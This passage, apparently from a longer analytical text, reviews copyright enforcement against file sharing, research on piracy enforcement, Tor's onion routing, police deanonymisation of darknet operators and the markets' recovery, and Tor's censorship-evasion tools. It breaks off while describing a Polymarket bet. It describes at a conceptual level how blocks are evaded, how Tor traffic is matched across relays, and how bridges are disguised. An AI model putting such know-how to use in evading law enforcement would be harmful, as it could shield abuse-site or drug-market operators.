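Kazaa, one of the next programs, had no index server. The program made a user's computer a "supernode" if it had a fast connection and enough storage. Other users' computers connected to a supernode and sent it lists of their files. A search went to the supernode, which passed it on to other supernodes. The download ran directly between two users. Grokster used the same protocol, and LimeWire and eDonkey had similar designs.

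The companies behind these programs could not remove a title from the index, because the index was on their users' machines. They could also cite a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that Sony was not liable when people copied television programmes with its Betamax video recorder, because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. A file-sharing program can likewise carry any kind of file.

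The Supreme Court still ruled against Grokster in 2005 because the company had encouraged copying, for example by marketing its software to Napster's users. The Court held that a company that takes active steps to induce infringement is liable for it, even if its product has lawful uses.

Courts also faulted companies for failing to filter out copyrighted files. An Australian court ruled against Kazaa because its owners could have built a copyright filter into the program on each user's computer. LimeWire built a filter in 2006 that recognised copyrighted files by a code calculated from their contents, but it stayed off unless the user turned it on. The American court that ruled against LimeWire in 2010 counted this against the company. A company with no server can still change what its program does on every user's machine, so it remains a point of control.

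### BitTorrent

Bram Cohen released BitTorrent in 2001 without any search function. Its purpose was speed. The program cuts a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads the file also uploads the pieces they already have, so a popular file downloads faster than an unpopular one. Twitter and Facebook have used it to distribute their own code. In its early form, a user found a film this way:

1. The user searched a website such as The Pirate Bay, which started in Sweden in 2003, and downloaded a small "torrent" file. This listed the film's pieces and the address of a tracker.
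2. The user's program contacted the tracker, a server that kept a list of the computers sharing that film.
3. The program connected to those computers and exchanged pieces with them.

Cohen's company condemned infringement, gave its program away and removed infringing files from its own search site. Hollywood never pursued the company as it had pursued Napster and LimeWire. Suing it would also have achieved little, because anyone could use the protocol for free and independent programmers had written hundreds of other BitTorrent programs.

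The film and music industries targeted the search sites and trackers instead, hundreds of which closed under threat of a lawsuit. The Pirate Bay stayed open, even though Swedish police raided it and took its servers in 2006 and a court convicted four of its operators in April 2009.

BitTorrent's developers and The Pirate Bay's operators then removed one dependency after another. Torrent files came to list several trackers run by other people, typically five, and The Pirate Bay shut down its own tracker. The site later replaced torrent files with magnet links, which contain little more than an identifier for a file. The user's program looks up the identifier in a distributed hash table, a directory of who is sharing what, divided among the participants' computers. To find an entry, the program contacts computers whose addresses it already has, and they direct it to others closer to that entry.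 Once it finds a few people sharing the file, it gets the addresses of more from their computers.

By 2012 The Pirate Bay had very little for police to seize. It rented servers in two countries from cloud companies that did not know who their customer was, and it published archives of its links so that anyone could rebuild the site. But people still had to be able to find the site, because most search by title and the distributed index can look up files only by identifier. Copyright owners could now target only the search sites, the users and internet providers.

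### Suing and warning users

The RIAA announced in 2003 that it would sue individual file sharers. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful, so someone with a few hundred songs risked financial ruin. In Tim Wu's formula, large damages raise the expected punishment only if people think they may be caught. Two studies described in *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) found that file sharing fell after the announcement. It rose again when the RIAA said it would go after only major offenders. Most of the files stayed available throughout, according to the review of earlier research in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020).

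Sweden provides the best test of a law aimed at users. From 1 April 2009, copyright owners with evidence against an internet address could ask a court to order the provider to name the customer. The law covered people who uploaded, so it threatened most BitTorrent users, who upload as they download. Swedish internet traffic fell by 40% overnight.

Adermon and Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform at the time. They used total internet traffic as a measure of piracy, assuming the law affected no other use of the internet. In the published version, *Piracy and music sales* (2014), they estimated that over six months the law reduced traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36%. The trial of The Pirate Bay's operators took place in the same weeks and probably added to the fear. The 2010 version found no significant effect on cinema tickets or DVDs.

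After six months the effects had almost disappeared. Several providers, including Tele2, had announced that they would destroy the records linking addresses to customers. Copyright owners had brought only a few cases, and by October 2010 appeals had kept every provider from handing over a name. People had probably worked out that the risk was small. The law was unpopular. The Pirate Party, which campaigned on this issue alone, won 7% of the Swedish vote in the European elections of June 2009.

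Under France's 2009 HADOPI law, file sharers received a warning for each of their first two offences and faced penalties such as losing their internet connection for the third. In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (2014), Danaher, Smith and two colleagues compared iTunes sales in France with those in other European countries and found that French sales rose by 20% to 25% as people became aware of the law. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert found in *Catch Me if You Can* (2018) that this gain shrank after six months. Another study of warning schemes in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue.

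### Closing the sites

By 2011 many people had gone back to central servers. In a German survey from that year, 80% of those who watched films and series from unlicensed sources mainly used streaming sites and cyberlockers, and 2% mainly used BitTorrent. Cyberlockers are companies that store large files for customers, who can share the download links with anyone. Linking sites sort these links and make them searchable. They were easier to use than BitTorrent, but they had owners, servers and advertising income.

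Megaupload, one of the biggest cyberlockers, held 25 petabytes of files and reportedly carried 4% of the world's internet traffic. On 19 January 2012 the US Department of Justice shut it down and seized its servers. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) measured the effect on digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. In the month before the shutdown, just under 2% of American internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with nearly 17% in Spain. If the closure pushed people to pay, sales should have risen most in the countries where the largest share of users had visited the site.

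Danaher and Smith estimated that Megaupload's closure raised the studios' digital film revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%. The same months a year later showed no such pattern. The study covered only 12 countries, though, and much of its result for sales depends on France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico, where Megaupload was most popular. The closure also scared two competitors, Filesonic and Fileserve, which within days let customers download only their own files, so the estimate covers more than the loss of one site. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, by Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, found that big films earned more in cinemas after the closure while small ones earned less, perhaps because the small films had relied on pirates to spread the word.

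The studios supplied the sales data that Danaher and Smith used, and the two researchers' centre at Carnegie Mellon University receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association. Danaher told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that studios cannot stop him from publishing results they dislike.

Kino.to, a German linking site, had no such large store of its own. It listed about 1.3 million links to films and series, almost all on cyberlockers run by others, and had 79% of the German market for unlicensed streaming. German police closed it on 8 June 2011, and courts later sent six of its managers to prison for up to four and a half years. Aguiar and colleagues had records of every web page that 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the UK visited in 2011. After the closure, Germans' visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5% compared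 with visits by people in the other countries. Visits by Kino.to's former users fell by about 27%, far less than the site's market share would suggest, because they moved to other pirate sites. Visits to licensed video services, cinema websites and DVD pages hardly changed.

News coverage of the closure also promoted piracy. Nearly half of the articles collected for the study mentioned alternative sites, and Germans who had never used kino.to but clicked on news about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. The closure also made the market harder to police, because an older rival and a new site each took about a third of it and 17 others shared the rest.

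Danaher, Hersh and colleagues attribute the different results to what each closure removed. Closing Megaupload destroyed the films and every link to them, and uploading them all again would have taken a lot of work. Closing kino.to removed only a catalogue, which others could quickly rebuild. This explanation seems right, but it rests on a comparison that includes only one large file store, Megaupload.

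Brazil is a partial counterexample. Police there closed MegafilmesHD, the country's most popular pirate site, in November 2015. It was a linking site like kino.to, and the films stayed online. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, followed 2,557 Brazilians for three months before and three months after the closure. It led MegafilmesHD users to make 20% more visits to other linking sites, but also 6% more to Netflix. Unlike the Germans in 2011, they had a cheap and popular subscription service to turn to.

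### Blocking sites

If police cannot reach a site, a court can order internet providers in its own country to block it. Providers usually do this by refusing to look up the site's domain name. British courts have ordered such blocks since 2011, and by April 2015 they covered more than 125 sites. Users can get around a block by switching to another pirate site, visiting a copy of the blocked site at a new address, or paying for a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

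Danaher, Hersh and colleagues studied three rounds of website blocking in the UK, using a market research company's records of people's web visits. Everyone faced the same blocks, but they affected someone who had visited the blocked sites 50 times a month much more than someone who had never used them, so the researchers checked whether the heaviest users changed their behaviour most.

- In May 2012 the providers blocked The Pirate Bay alone. Visits to it fell by 80% to 95%, but its users went to other torrent sites and VPNs, and there was no lasting increase in licensed viewing. A Dutch study of blocking the same site also found no lasting fall in piracy.
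- In November 2013 they blocked 19 sites. Visits to other cyberlockers fell, visits to other torrent sites did not, and use of VPNs rose. The blocked sites' users made about 8% more visits to paid streaming services than they otherwise would have.
- In November 2014 they blocked 53 sites. Visits to the remaining pirate sites fell too, although the researchers think their method exaggerates the size of this fall. Paid streaming visits rose by 7% to 12%.

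Their explanation is that a user can replace one blocked site in a few minutes, but blocking 53 sites leaves few alternatives that the user already knows and trusts. The 2013 results support this. Visits fell at the cyberlockers, which people had been reaching through the blocked linking sites, but not at torrent sites, which people reach in other ways. If fear of punishment had caused the drop, visits to both should have fallen.

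The increase of 7% to 12% amounted to only one extra visit to a paid service every four to six months for each person affected. It may also depend heavily on a few people. In the simple averages for 2014, the 122 heaviest users of the blocked sites went from 1.0 to 3.2 paid visits a month, while people who had used those sites 5 to 50 times a month increased their paid viewing by less than people who had hardly used them. The statistical model, unlike these averages, allows for differences between individuals, but a result that may rest on such a small group deserves some caution.

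### Cox v. Sony

In the United States, copyright owners tried to make internet providers disconnect customers who kept infringing. The 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects providers from liability for their customers' copying if they meet certain conditions, including having a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Providers without such a policy risked liability.

Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of subscribers, received notice of 163,148 infringements over two years and closed 32 accounts, according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement*. Sony and other music companies sued in 2018. Courts found that Cox's policy was too weak to qualify for the law's protection from liability, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the finding of vicarious liability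 because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and earned nothing extra from infringement, but it upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox kept serving people it knew were infringing.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed this. The Court held that contributory infringement requires intent, which can be shown only if the company induced the infringement, as Grokster did, or provided a service tailored to infringement, meaning one without substantial lawful uses. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Cox had not promoted copying, and internet access has many lawful uses.

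Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to these two routes. She wrote that providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to keep following the 1998 law. The majority answered that the law had never required providers to meet its conditions and had only offered a defence to those that did.

This leaves fairly little pressure on American providers. Vicarious liability still exists but is hard to apply to a company that charges everyone the same. The law firm Cooley still advises providers to keep reasonable policies. Copyright owners can sue users, but, as Cox pointed out, one internet address may serve a whole household, café or university. Congress could write its own rule on liability or make the 1998 law's conditions compulsory. The ruling does not affect blocking orders like the British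 ones, which do not require the provider to have done anything wrong.

The ruling confirms the lesson designers could draw from Grokster and BitTorrent. Someone who publishes a general-purpose protocol without promoting infringement faces little risk under American copyright law, even if they know many people will use it to infringe.

### How long the effects lasted

Most of the researchers stopped watching within a few months.

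| Action | Observed afterwards | What happened to the effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish law, 2009 | About nine months | Almost gone after six months, except for digital music sales | Adermon and Liang |
| Kino.to closed, 2011 | Six months | Fall in piracy "short-lived" | Peukert and colleagues |
| Megaupload closed, 2012 | 18 weeks | No clear sign of fading | Danaher and Smith |
| The Pirate Bay blocked in the UK, 2012 | Three months | Any rise in licensed viewing gone after one month | Danaher and colleagues (2020) |
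| 19 and 53 sites blocked in the UK, 2013 and 2014 | Three months each | Still present | Danaher and colleagues (2020) |
| MegafilmesHD closed, 2015 | Three months | Netflix use still up, and the move to other pirate sites shrinking | Danaher and colleagues (2025) |

The description of the kino.to result comes from *Catch Me if You Can* (Peukert, Aguiar and Claussen, 2016), an earlier version of that study.

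### Did licensed streaming do more than enforcement?

Many people believe that cheap licensed streaming reduced piracy more than lawsuits, closures and blocks did. No study in this group tests this directly, since that would require years of data from similar countries that had streaming but no enforcement. There is some indirect evidence.

In Sweden, only the gain in digital music sales lasted after fear of the new law faded, which Adermon and Liang took as a sign that better licensed services were the way forward. Swedish music sales rose 18% in 2009 while the world market shrank, but Beard's *Swedish music sales rise post-piracy* (2009) treated the law as only one possible cause.

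Paid streaming also grew quickly among people whom enforcement barely touched. Around the time of the 2014 blocks, Britons who had visited the blocked sites less than once a month increased their visits to paid streaming services from 1.5 to 2.2 a month. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues estimated that the blocks brought in 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers across all licensed services, or 2.3% to 3.1% of the 1.9 million subscribers that Netflix alone gained in the UK between 2014 and 2015. They call the 44,000 to 60,000 a monthly gain but compare it with a whole year of Netflix's growth. If the blocks had brought in that many people every month for a year, the share would be 28% to 38%, which would still mean that most of Netflix's growth had other causes.

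Enforcement did move some people to licensed services sooner than they would have gone otherwise. The increases in licensed use after the Megaupload closure and the larger British blocks are hard to explain by the general growth of streaming, because they were greatest in the places, or among the people, that had relied most on the lost sites. The gains after Megaupload closed also came from purchases and rentals of single films rather than from subscriptions.

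Licensed streaming probably mattered more than enforcement over the long run, because enforcement had small effects that often faded, while the paid services kept growing. But the two also worked together. When kino.to closed in 2011, Europeans could not yet subscribe to a flat-rate service like Netflix, and kino.to's users moved to other pirate sites. When the Brazilian site closed four years later, some of its users went to Netflix. Students and unemployed people were less likely to switch, and Danaher, Hersh and Smith suggest cheaper or advertising-funded subscriptions to reach them.

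## Tor: hiding who is talking to whom

People sharing a file over BitTorrent can see each other's internet addresses, which is how copyright owners found people to sue. Tor hides a user's address from the websites they visit, and it prevents their internet provider from seeing which websites those are.

### One message, three relays

Suppose Alice wants to read a newspaper's website privately. Her Tor program chooses three relays, which are volunteer-run computers that pass on other people's traffic. It sets up a separate encryption key with each relay and wraps her request in three layers of encryption.

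1. The first relay removes the outer layer and passes the rest to the second. It knows Alice's internet address but cannot read the request or see where it will end up.
2. The second relay removes another layer and passes the rest to the third. It knows only the relays on either side of it.
3. The third relay removes the last layer and sends the request to the newspaper. It knows which site somebody is visiting but not who.

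The reply returns along the same path. Each relay adds a layer of encryption, and Alice's program removes all three. Onion routing is named after these layers.

Three relays are better than two because, in a chain of two, the relay that knows the user and the relay that knows the destination could identify each other. The relays also delete their keys after use, so police who later seize one cannot decrypt traffic they recorded earlier. A path that crosses several countries makes court orders less useful. Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson's *Tor* (2004), the paper that introduced the network, gives a recent example of such an order, in which a German court forced an earlier anonymity service with fixed routes to add a backdoor.

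Tor can hide a website too. The 2004 paper called such sites hidden services, and they are now known as onion services. They work like this:

1. The site's computer creates a pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private. The site's address, which ends in .onion, comes from the public key.
2. The computer connects through Tor to several relays and asks them to take requests on its behalf. It publishes a list of these relays, signed with its private key.
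3. Alice's program reads the list, picks another relay as a meeting point, and sends the site a message, through one of the listed relays, saying where to meet.
4. The site connects to the meeting point through its own chain of relays. The meeting point joins the two chains, but cannot read what passes through it or tell who is at either end.

No registry issues .onion addresses, so a court cannot order a registrar to suspend one. Outsiders also don't know which company hosts the site, or in which country. An onion service can therefore hide both its operator and most of the network from regulators, as long as the operator makes no mistakes. Drug markets that run as onion services also avoid banks by taking payment in cryptocurrency, but their sellers still have to mail the drugs to the buyer's address.

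### The limits its designers stated

Tor passes traffic on quickly because long delays would make web browsing impractical. A burst of data leaving Alice's computer therefore reaches the newspaper a moment later with much the same timing and size. Anyone who can watch both ends can match the traffic without breaking any encryption. Dingledine and colleagues wrote that Tor "does not claim to completely solve" this problem. Anonymous email systems resist this kind of matching better because they can delay and reorder messages.

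Researchers at Columbia University later tested how well the matching works. They altered the pattern of traffic at the server and looked for the same alteration on the user's side, using the summary records that network equipment keeps. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tor Project Plays Down Privacy Fears Raised by Research*, they identified the source in 81% of their real-world experiments, with an average false positive rate of 6.4%. At that rate, comparing one connection with 10,000 possible sources would produce about 640 wrong matches, so the method is much better at confirming a suspicion than at finding a suspect among many users.

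An attacker can also run relays and hope that Alice picks two of them. If the attacker controls *m* of the network's *N* relays, they will see both ends of at most about (*m*/*N*)² of the traffic. With 10% of the relays, they would see both ends of about 1%, although they can see more by running relays that attract more than their share of users. *Hacker hijacks 10% of Tor exit nodes* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported that in October 2026 a hacker hijacked more than 10% of Tor's exit relays, the ones at the end of the chain. These relays alone would not have identified anyone, because the hacker also needed to see the entry side. But an exit relay can read anything that the user and the website have not encrypted between themselves.

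Two other limits matter for regulators. Tor does not hide that somebody is using it. It is also partly centralised, because a small group of directory servers votes on which relays belong in the public list. There were three of these servers in 2004, and the designers expected up to nine. If an attacker destroyed more than half of them, Tor programs would no longer trust the list automatically, and people would have to step in.

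### A Navy project

Onion routing came from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Syverson wrote in *Practical Vulnerabilities of the Tor Anonymity Network* that Tor's original purpose was to protect military communications and people who gather intelligence from public sources. The Navy had a good reason to share it, because if only sailors and spies used the network, any connection leaving it would belong to one of them. The 2004 paper noted that anonymity systems "hide users among users", so Tor needed to be easy to use and attract many kinds of people.

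The Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported the early work. The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, dates from 2006. For years the US government supplied most of its budget, largely to help people in censored countries get online.

The funding gives Tor no special legal protection, but it did make it hard to argue that the network has no lawful purpose, an argument that matters under the American copyright cases. In 2004, a year before the Supreme Court held Grokster liable for courting Napster's users, Tor's designers wrote that they were "not eager to attract the Kazaa or warez communities" ("warez" is pirated software). They wanted a reputation for privacy, human rights and research, partly because a bad reputation would drive away the respectable users who help hide the others.

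American prosecutors have gone after people who used Tor and left its developers alone. It is hard to say how much the government's funding explains this, since BitTorrent's inventor had no such backing and Hollywood left him alone too. The funding also did not stop other parts of the government from attacking the network. In a presentation that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the National Security Agency complained that it would never be able to identify all Tor users all the time, though it could identify a few.

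### How police found particular people

The police often needed to unmask only a few people, those running a market or an abuse site. Most technical research looks for flaws in Tor's protocol, but *Onion Services in the Wild* (Tippe and Tippe, 2024) examines how people who use or run onion services lose their anonymity in practice. The best-known cases involve a mixture of methods.

Silk Road, which opened in 2011, was the first large drug market to combine Tor with bitcoin. Its founder, Ross Ulbricht, advertised the site on a web forum in its first days and later posted his personal email address from the same forum account. Police also made purchases on Silk Road and took over some of its users' accounts. They arrested Ulbricht in October 2013 while he was logged in as the site's administrator. The FBI said it had found the server because the login page leaked its real address, which would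 mean Ulbricht had set up the site badly. Several security experts doubted this explanation, so the public may not know how agents found the server. A judge sentenced Ulbricht to life in prison in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

Operation Onymous, in November 2014, is the clearest case of an attack on Tor itself. Police in Europe and the United States closed several markets, including Silk Road 2, the successor to Silk Road, and arrested 17 people. Earlier that year, somebody had added relays to Tor to mark traffic with a hidden signal. A relay that handled lookups for onion services wrote the signal, and an entry relay under the same control read it, linking the user's address to the site. The Tor Project discovered and removed these relays in July. A court order in the case of a Silk Road 2 staff member later confirmed that Carnegie Mellon University researchers,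 funded by the Defense Department, had identified his internet address, and that the government had subpoenaed it from them. Silk Road 2 also had weaknesses unrelated to Tor. An undercover agent had joined its staff at the start, and its administrator had rented the server using his own email address.

In 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a child abuse site on Tor whose owner had misconfigured the server so that its real IP address was visible. It ran the site for 13 days and sent visitors code that exploited a flaw in Tor Browser, the version of Firefox that most people use to reach Tor. The code made visitors' computers send the FBI their real IP addresses. The FBI collected more than 8,000 addresses in 120 countries under a warrant from one magistrate in Virginia. Several courts held that the magistrate could not authorise searches outside the district, though most still admitted the evidence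 because the agents had acted in good faith. A change to the federal rules in December 2016 gave magistrates the power to authorise such searches.

AlphaBay was the largest darknet market of 2017. It was an onion service that accepted several cryptocurrencies, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Its founder, Alexandre Cazes, had left his personal email address in the header of the site's early messages to new members. Thai police arrested him on 5 July 2017, and he killed himself in prison a week later. The FBI kept quiet about its part in the closure, and many AlphaBay users moved to a smaller market called Hansa.

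The Dutch police had been running Hansa since 20 June. A tip about the location of its server had started a year-long investigation, which ended with its administrators arrested in Germany and the police holding a copy of its servers. The police switched off encryption for personal messages to read the street addresses that buyers sent to sellers. IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018), from a network of drug policy organisations, records that the police watched about 1,000 transactions a day for 27 days and collected 10,000 postal addresses.

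In September 2024, the German public broadcaster ARD reported that German police had used the matching attack from the 2004 paper while investigating Boystown, a child abuse site. Police watched Tor relays for long periods. One suspect used a chat program that ran over Tor, and police compared the timing of messages and traffic to work out which entry relay the suspect's computer used. A court then ordered the phone company Telefónica to find out which of its customers connected to that relay. The Tor Project replied that the suspect had used an old version of the chat program, which lacked a defence that later versions have. The attack still requires police to watch many relays. Germany hosts many of them, which weakens the protection that users get from paths that cross borders.

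### What closing the markets achieved

The FBI estimated that Silk Road took in about $200 million in its two and a half years. This was far less than 1% of the world drug trade. When it closed, its customers went elsewhere. Over the next six weeks, the number of sellers doubled at one rival, Black Market Reloaded, and more than quadrupled at another, Sheep.

*Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) examines whether Operation Onymous did any better. It uses copies of five markets' pages that an independent researcher had saved almost every week. The copies cover 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it. Police had closed three of the markets, while Agora and Evolution stayed open. Buyers usually leave feedback after a purchase, so the paper uses the number of feedback messages to estimate sales.

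Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police had not touched, then rose to about twice their earlier level. The number of active sellers also fell, but by March 2015 it was almost back to its October peak, though two markets remained instead of five. Buyers seem to have become more cautious for a while and bought from fewer sellers.

Prices hardly moved after the operation, with average weekly changes below 2%. One standard theory of drug enforcement treats police pressure as a kind of tax, in which sellers charge more to make up for the added risk and customers buy less. The remaining sellers may not have felt in greater danger, or may have been unable to raise prices against so many competitors. They could also have kept the same price and sent weaker drugs, which the data cannot show.

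The researchers then looked for the sellers by name. This table shows the share who were selling on Agora or Evolution after the operation.

| Where they had sold before | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on Agora or Evolution | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| On both kinds of market | 86% | 88% | 89% |

More than nine in ten sellers from the closed markets disappeared after the operation, but some may have returned under new names, moved to smaller markets or gone back to selling on the street. About a fifth to a quarter of sellers on the open markets also disappeared, so some turnover is normal. Even if most of the old sellers did give up, others took their place within a few months. The saved copies were incomplete, and the researchers considered them too poor for formal statistical tests, so the size of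 these changes is uncertain, though their direction is fairly clear.

A second study, *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, covered 39 markets from October 2013 to November 2015. It estimated that 627 sellers disappeared after Operation Onymous, a police operation in 17 countries, and that 910 disappeared after the Evolution market closed in March 2015. Evolution's owners had closed the site themselves and stolen their customers' money.

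The Dutch police hoped to create the same kind of distrust. According to *Operation Bayonet*, a magazine account of the Hansa case, buyers and sellers usually just moved to the next market on the list. In *Lost in the Dream?*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) checked whether this happened again by studying Dream Market, the largest market left. The number of new users there rose from about 20 a day to more than 60, and reached 180 on some days. The new users included 220 sellers who registered in July and August 2017. The researchers traced these sellers' histories by username and by PGP key, a cryptographic key used to prove identity.

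Half of the 220 had sold on AlphaBay, 2% on Hansa and 8% on both. (The paper's text gives the AlphaBay share as 40%, but its chart and its count of 131 sellers with a known past both imply 50%.) The other 40% had no known history. A third of the 131 had changed their username, key or both. The number of apparently new sellers began to climb just as the Dutch police announced what they had done, while arrivals from Hansa levelled off. Van Wegberg and Verburgh concluded that many sellers had abandoned their old identities and started again.

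That would be a real loss for them, since a seller with no reputation has to win every customer from scratch. The evidence for it is suggestive but weak. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so it would have produced few migrants anyway. The researchers could not tell how many of the apparently new sellers were returning ones, and they did not know what share of sellers are new in an ordinary month. Their observations also ended after two months.

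The markets have continued to operate, and police have continued to close them. Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market* describes a German-led operation in June 2025 against Archetyp, which had more than half a million users and 17,000 listings. Police have also put more effort into individual buyers and sellers. In Operation TorNado, from May 2025 to October 2026, they arrested 354 people, 132 of them in the United States, and seized 5.7 tonnes of drugs and more than $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency (King 2026, *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*). Those arrested included customers as well as dealers (Zorz 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*).

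### Blocking the whole network

A government that wants to keep its citizens from reading foreign news can block Tor without knowing who uses it. This was easy at first, because the list of Tor relays is public and a censor could refuse connections to every address on it. China did so in 2009.

The Tor Project responded with bridges, which are relays that it leaves off the public list. It gives out their addresses a few at a time, by email or through a website, so that a censor cannot easily collect them all. China's censors collected many of them anyway, then found a way to discover the rest. When the Great Firewall, China's filtering system, detected a connection that looked like Tor's, it used its own computer to try to start a Tor connection with the same address. If the machine there responded correctly, the firewall blocked it, often within minutes.

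Tor's developers responded by disguising the traffic:

- obfs4 makes a connection look like random data. The bridge answers only visitors who already know a secret that comes with its address, so the firewall's test gets no reply.
- meek made it look as if the user was visiting a large cloud company such as Google or Amazon. Blocking it meant blocking everything else on that company's servers. Google and Amazon put a stop to this technique in 2018.
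- Snowflake passes traffic through the web browsers of volunteers, who come and go so fast that a list of their addresses soon goes out of date. The connection looks like a video call.
- WebTunnel, the newest of the four, imitates an ordinary encrypted visit to a website.

Tor's disguises all work only as long as blocking them would also break something the government wants to keep. In late 2021 China began blocking traffic because it looked random, as obfs4 traffic does. Researchers who worked out the new rules estimated that applying them to all traffic would have blocked about 0.6% of normal traffic by mistake. The censors limited the damage by using the rules only on connections to certain foreign data centres, and on only about a quarter of those.

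Russia had more than 300,000 daily Tor users, second only to the United States, when it started blocking the network in December 2021 with filtering equipment it had required internet providers to install. Russians soon became the largest group of Snowflake users. The censors blocked Snowflake too, using a small detail that distinguished it from real video calls, and the developers removed that detail.

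Since then the Russian government has spent far more on blocking. Its budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). The digital ministry also wants to make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users. The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026) reported a proposal in the ministry to use AI to block VPNs with 95% effectiveness. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) describes app stores removing VPN programs, which extends the controls to phones. These measures mainly target VPNs, which many more Russians use, but the same equipment filters Tor.

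Disguising Tor traffic as visits to ordinary websites fails if those sites are blocked too, and more money can't fix that. During some of the mobile internet shutdowns that began in 2025, Russian phone companies have let customers reach only an approved list of sites, so a connection disguised as a visit to any other site fails. This hurts the economy, and few governments would do it all the time. But a state that accepts the damage can keep most people off Tor without finding a flaw in the software.

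### Who uses Tor, and for what

The police and the censors disagree about Tor partly because its uses vary from country to country. Lindner's *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* summarises the best-known measurement of this variation, which he published with Eric Jardine and Gareth Owenson in 2020. The three researchers ran about 1% of Tor's entry relays for several months and recorded each user's country and whether the user was visiting an onion service or an ordinary website, but they could not see which one.

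On an average day, 6.7% of Tor users visited onion services. The share was about 7.8% in countries that Freedom House rates as free and about 4.8% in those it rates as not free. Jardine and his co-authors concluded that the harm from Tor falls mostly on free countries, while people in repressive ones use it more to reach the ordinary web.

This assumes that a visit to an onion service is probably harmful and a visit to an ordinary website is probably not. Critics objected that some onion services are legal, such as the versions of Facebook and the BBC's site for people who cannot reach the usual address. The researchers acknowledged exceptions but thought the assumption accurate enough for their purposes, according to Inverse's *Peel back the layers*. The assumption can also fail in the other direction, since people can commit fraud or harass others on ordinary websites. The study also missed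 everyone who connected through a bridge, because its relays were on the public list. Many of those people live under censorship, and including them would probably have made the difference between countries larger.

Studies of the sites themselves give the assumption some support. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 survey in which 206 of 1,171 onion services shared child abuse material, and other work that found such sites were the most visited. But visit counts can mislead. In SC Media's *Tor creators debate research saying 80 percent of dark web traffic attributed*, Nick Mathewson, one of Tor's designers, objects to an earlier study that counted requests for onion addresses. Someone who spends hours on one site makes about one request, while someone who glances at 100 sites makes about 100, so a few obsessive users can dominate the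 total. Jardine's study avoids this problem by counting users.

The finding that most Tor users, in every kind of country, go to ordinary websites seems reliable. But percentages of users don't measure how much harm or good those users do, because a cannabis buyer, a distributor of abuse images and a dissident each count as one user.

### The volunteers

Tor still depends on relay operators, who are easy to find. The network has more than 7,000 relays, up from 32 in 2004, and about two million daily users. Exit relay operators face the most risk, because crimes committed through Tor appear to come from their addresses. The 2004 paper warned that the network would need "volunteers who can tolerate some political heat".

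Some people who run exit relays have faced criminal cases or police searches over other people's traffic. In 2014 an Austrian court convicted a relay operator of helping to distribute abuse images that somebody else had sent through his relay. Russian police arrested Dmitry Bogatov, a mathematics teacher in Moscow, in 2017 over posts calling for unrest that had come from his relay, and dropped the case a year later. In August 2024 German police searched the premises of a small association that runs exit relays. In most democracies the law favours the operators. EU rules generally protect those who merely pass on other people's data, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has long told operators that it knows of nobody convicted in the United States for running a relay. Still, for people who run relays as a hobby, even a few home searches would be enough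 to discourage volunteering.

An attacker can also make relays too much trouble to run. Outlook India's *Tor Network DDoS Attack* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a flood of traffic overwhelmed many relays and disrupted parts of the network, and that the Tor Project released an emergency update to help operators resist it. Tor's designers had foreseen this kind of attack and pointed out that an unreliable network pushes users towards less anonymous services, where they may be easier to catch.

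## Blockchain-based markets: rules that run without a company

The owners of the Evolution drug market could steal their customers' money because they held it. Full Tilt also held its players' balances, and could not repay them. A smart contract holds the money instead of the operator. It is a program stored on a blockchain that receives money and pays it out under rules that anyone can read. The computers that maintain the blockchain all run the program and have to agree on the result, so nobody can quietly change who gets paid.

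### One bet, from deposit to payout

The best-known market of this kind is Polymarket, which Shayne Coplan started in New York in 2020. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the corruption research group ACDC, counted $54.4 billion in bets on 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and March 2026. Most customers bet small amounts. Pew Research Center (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks that spring and found that the median account made 46 trades and the average trade was worth $6.50.

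Suppose a customer wants to bet that a candidate will win an election, and the market price implies a 40% chance.

1. Deposit. The customer sends $40 in USD Coin (USDC) to a wallet, an address on the blockchain that only the holder of a secret key can spend from. Circle, an American company, issues USDC and promises to exchange each coin for a dollar.
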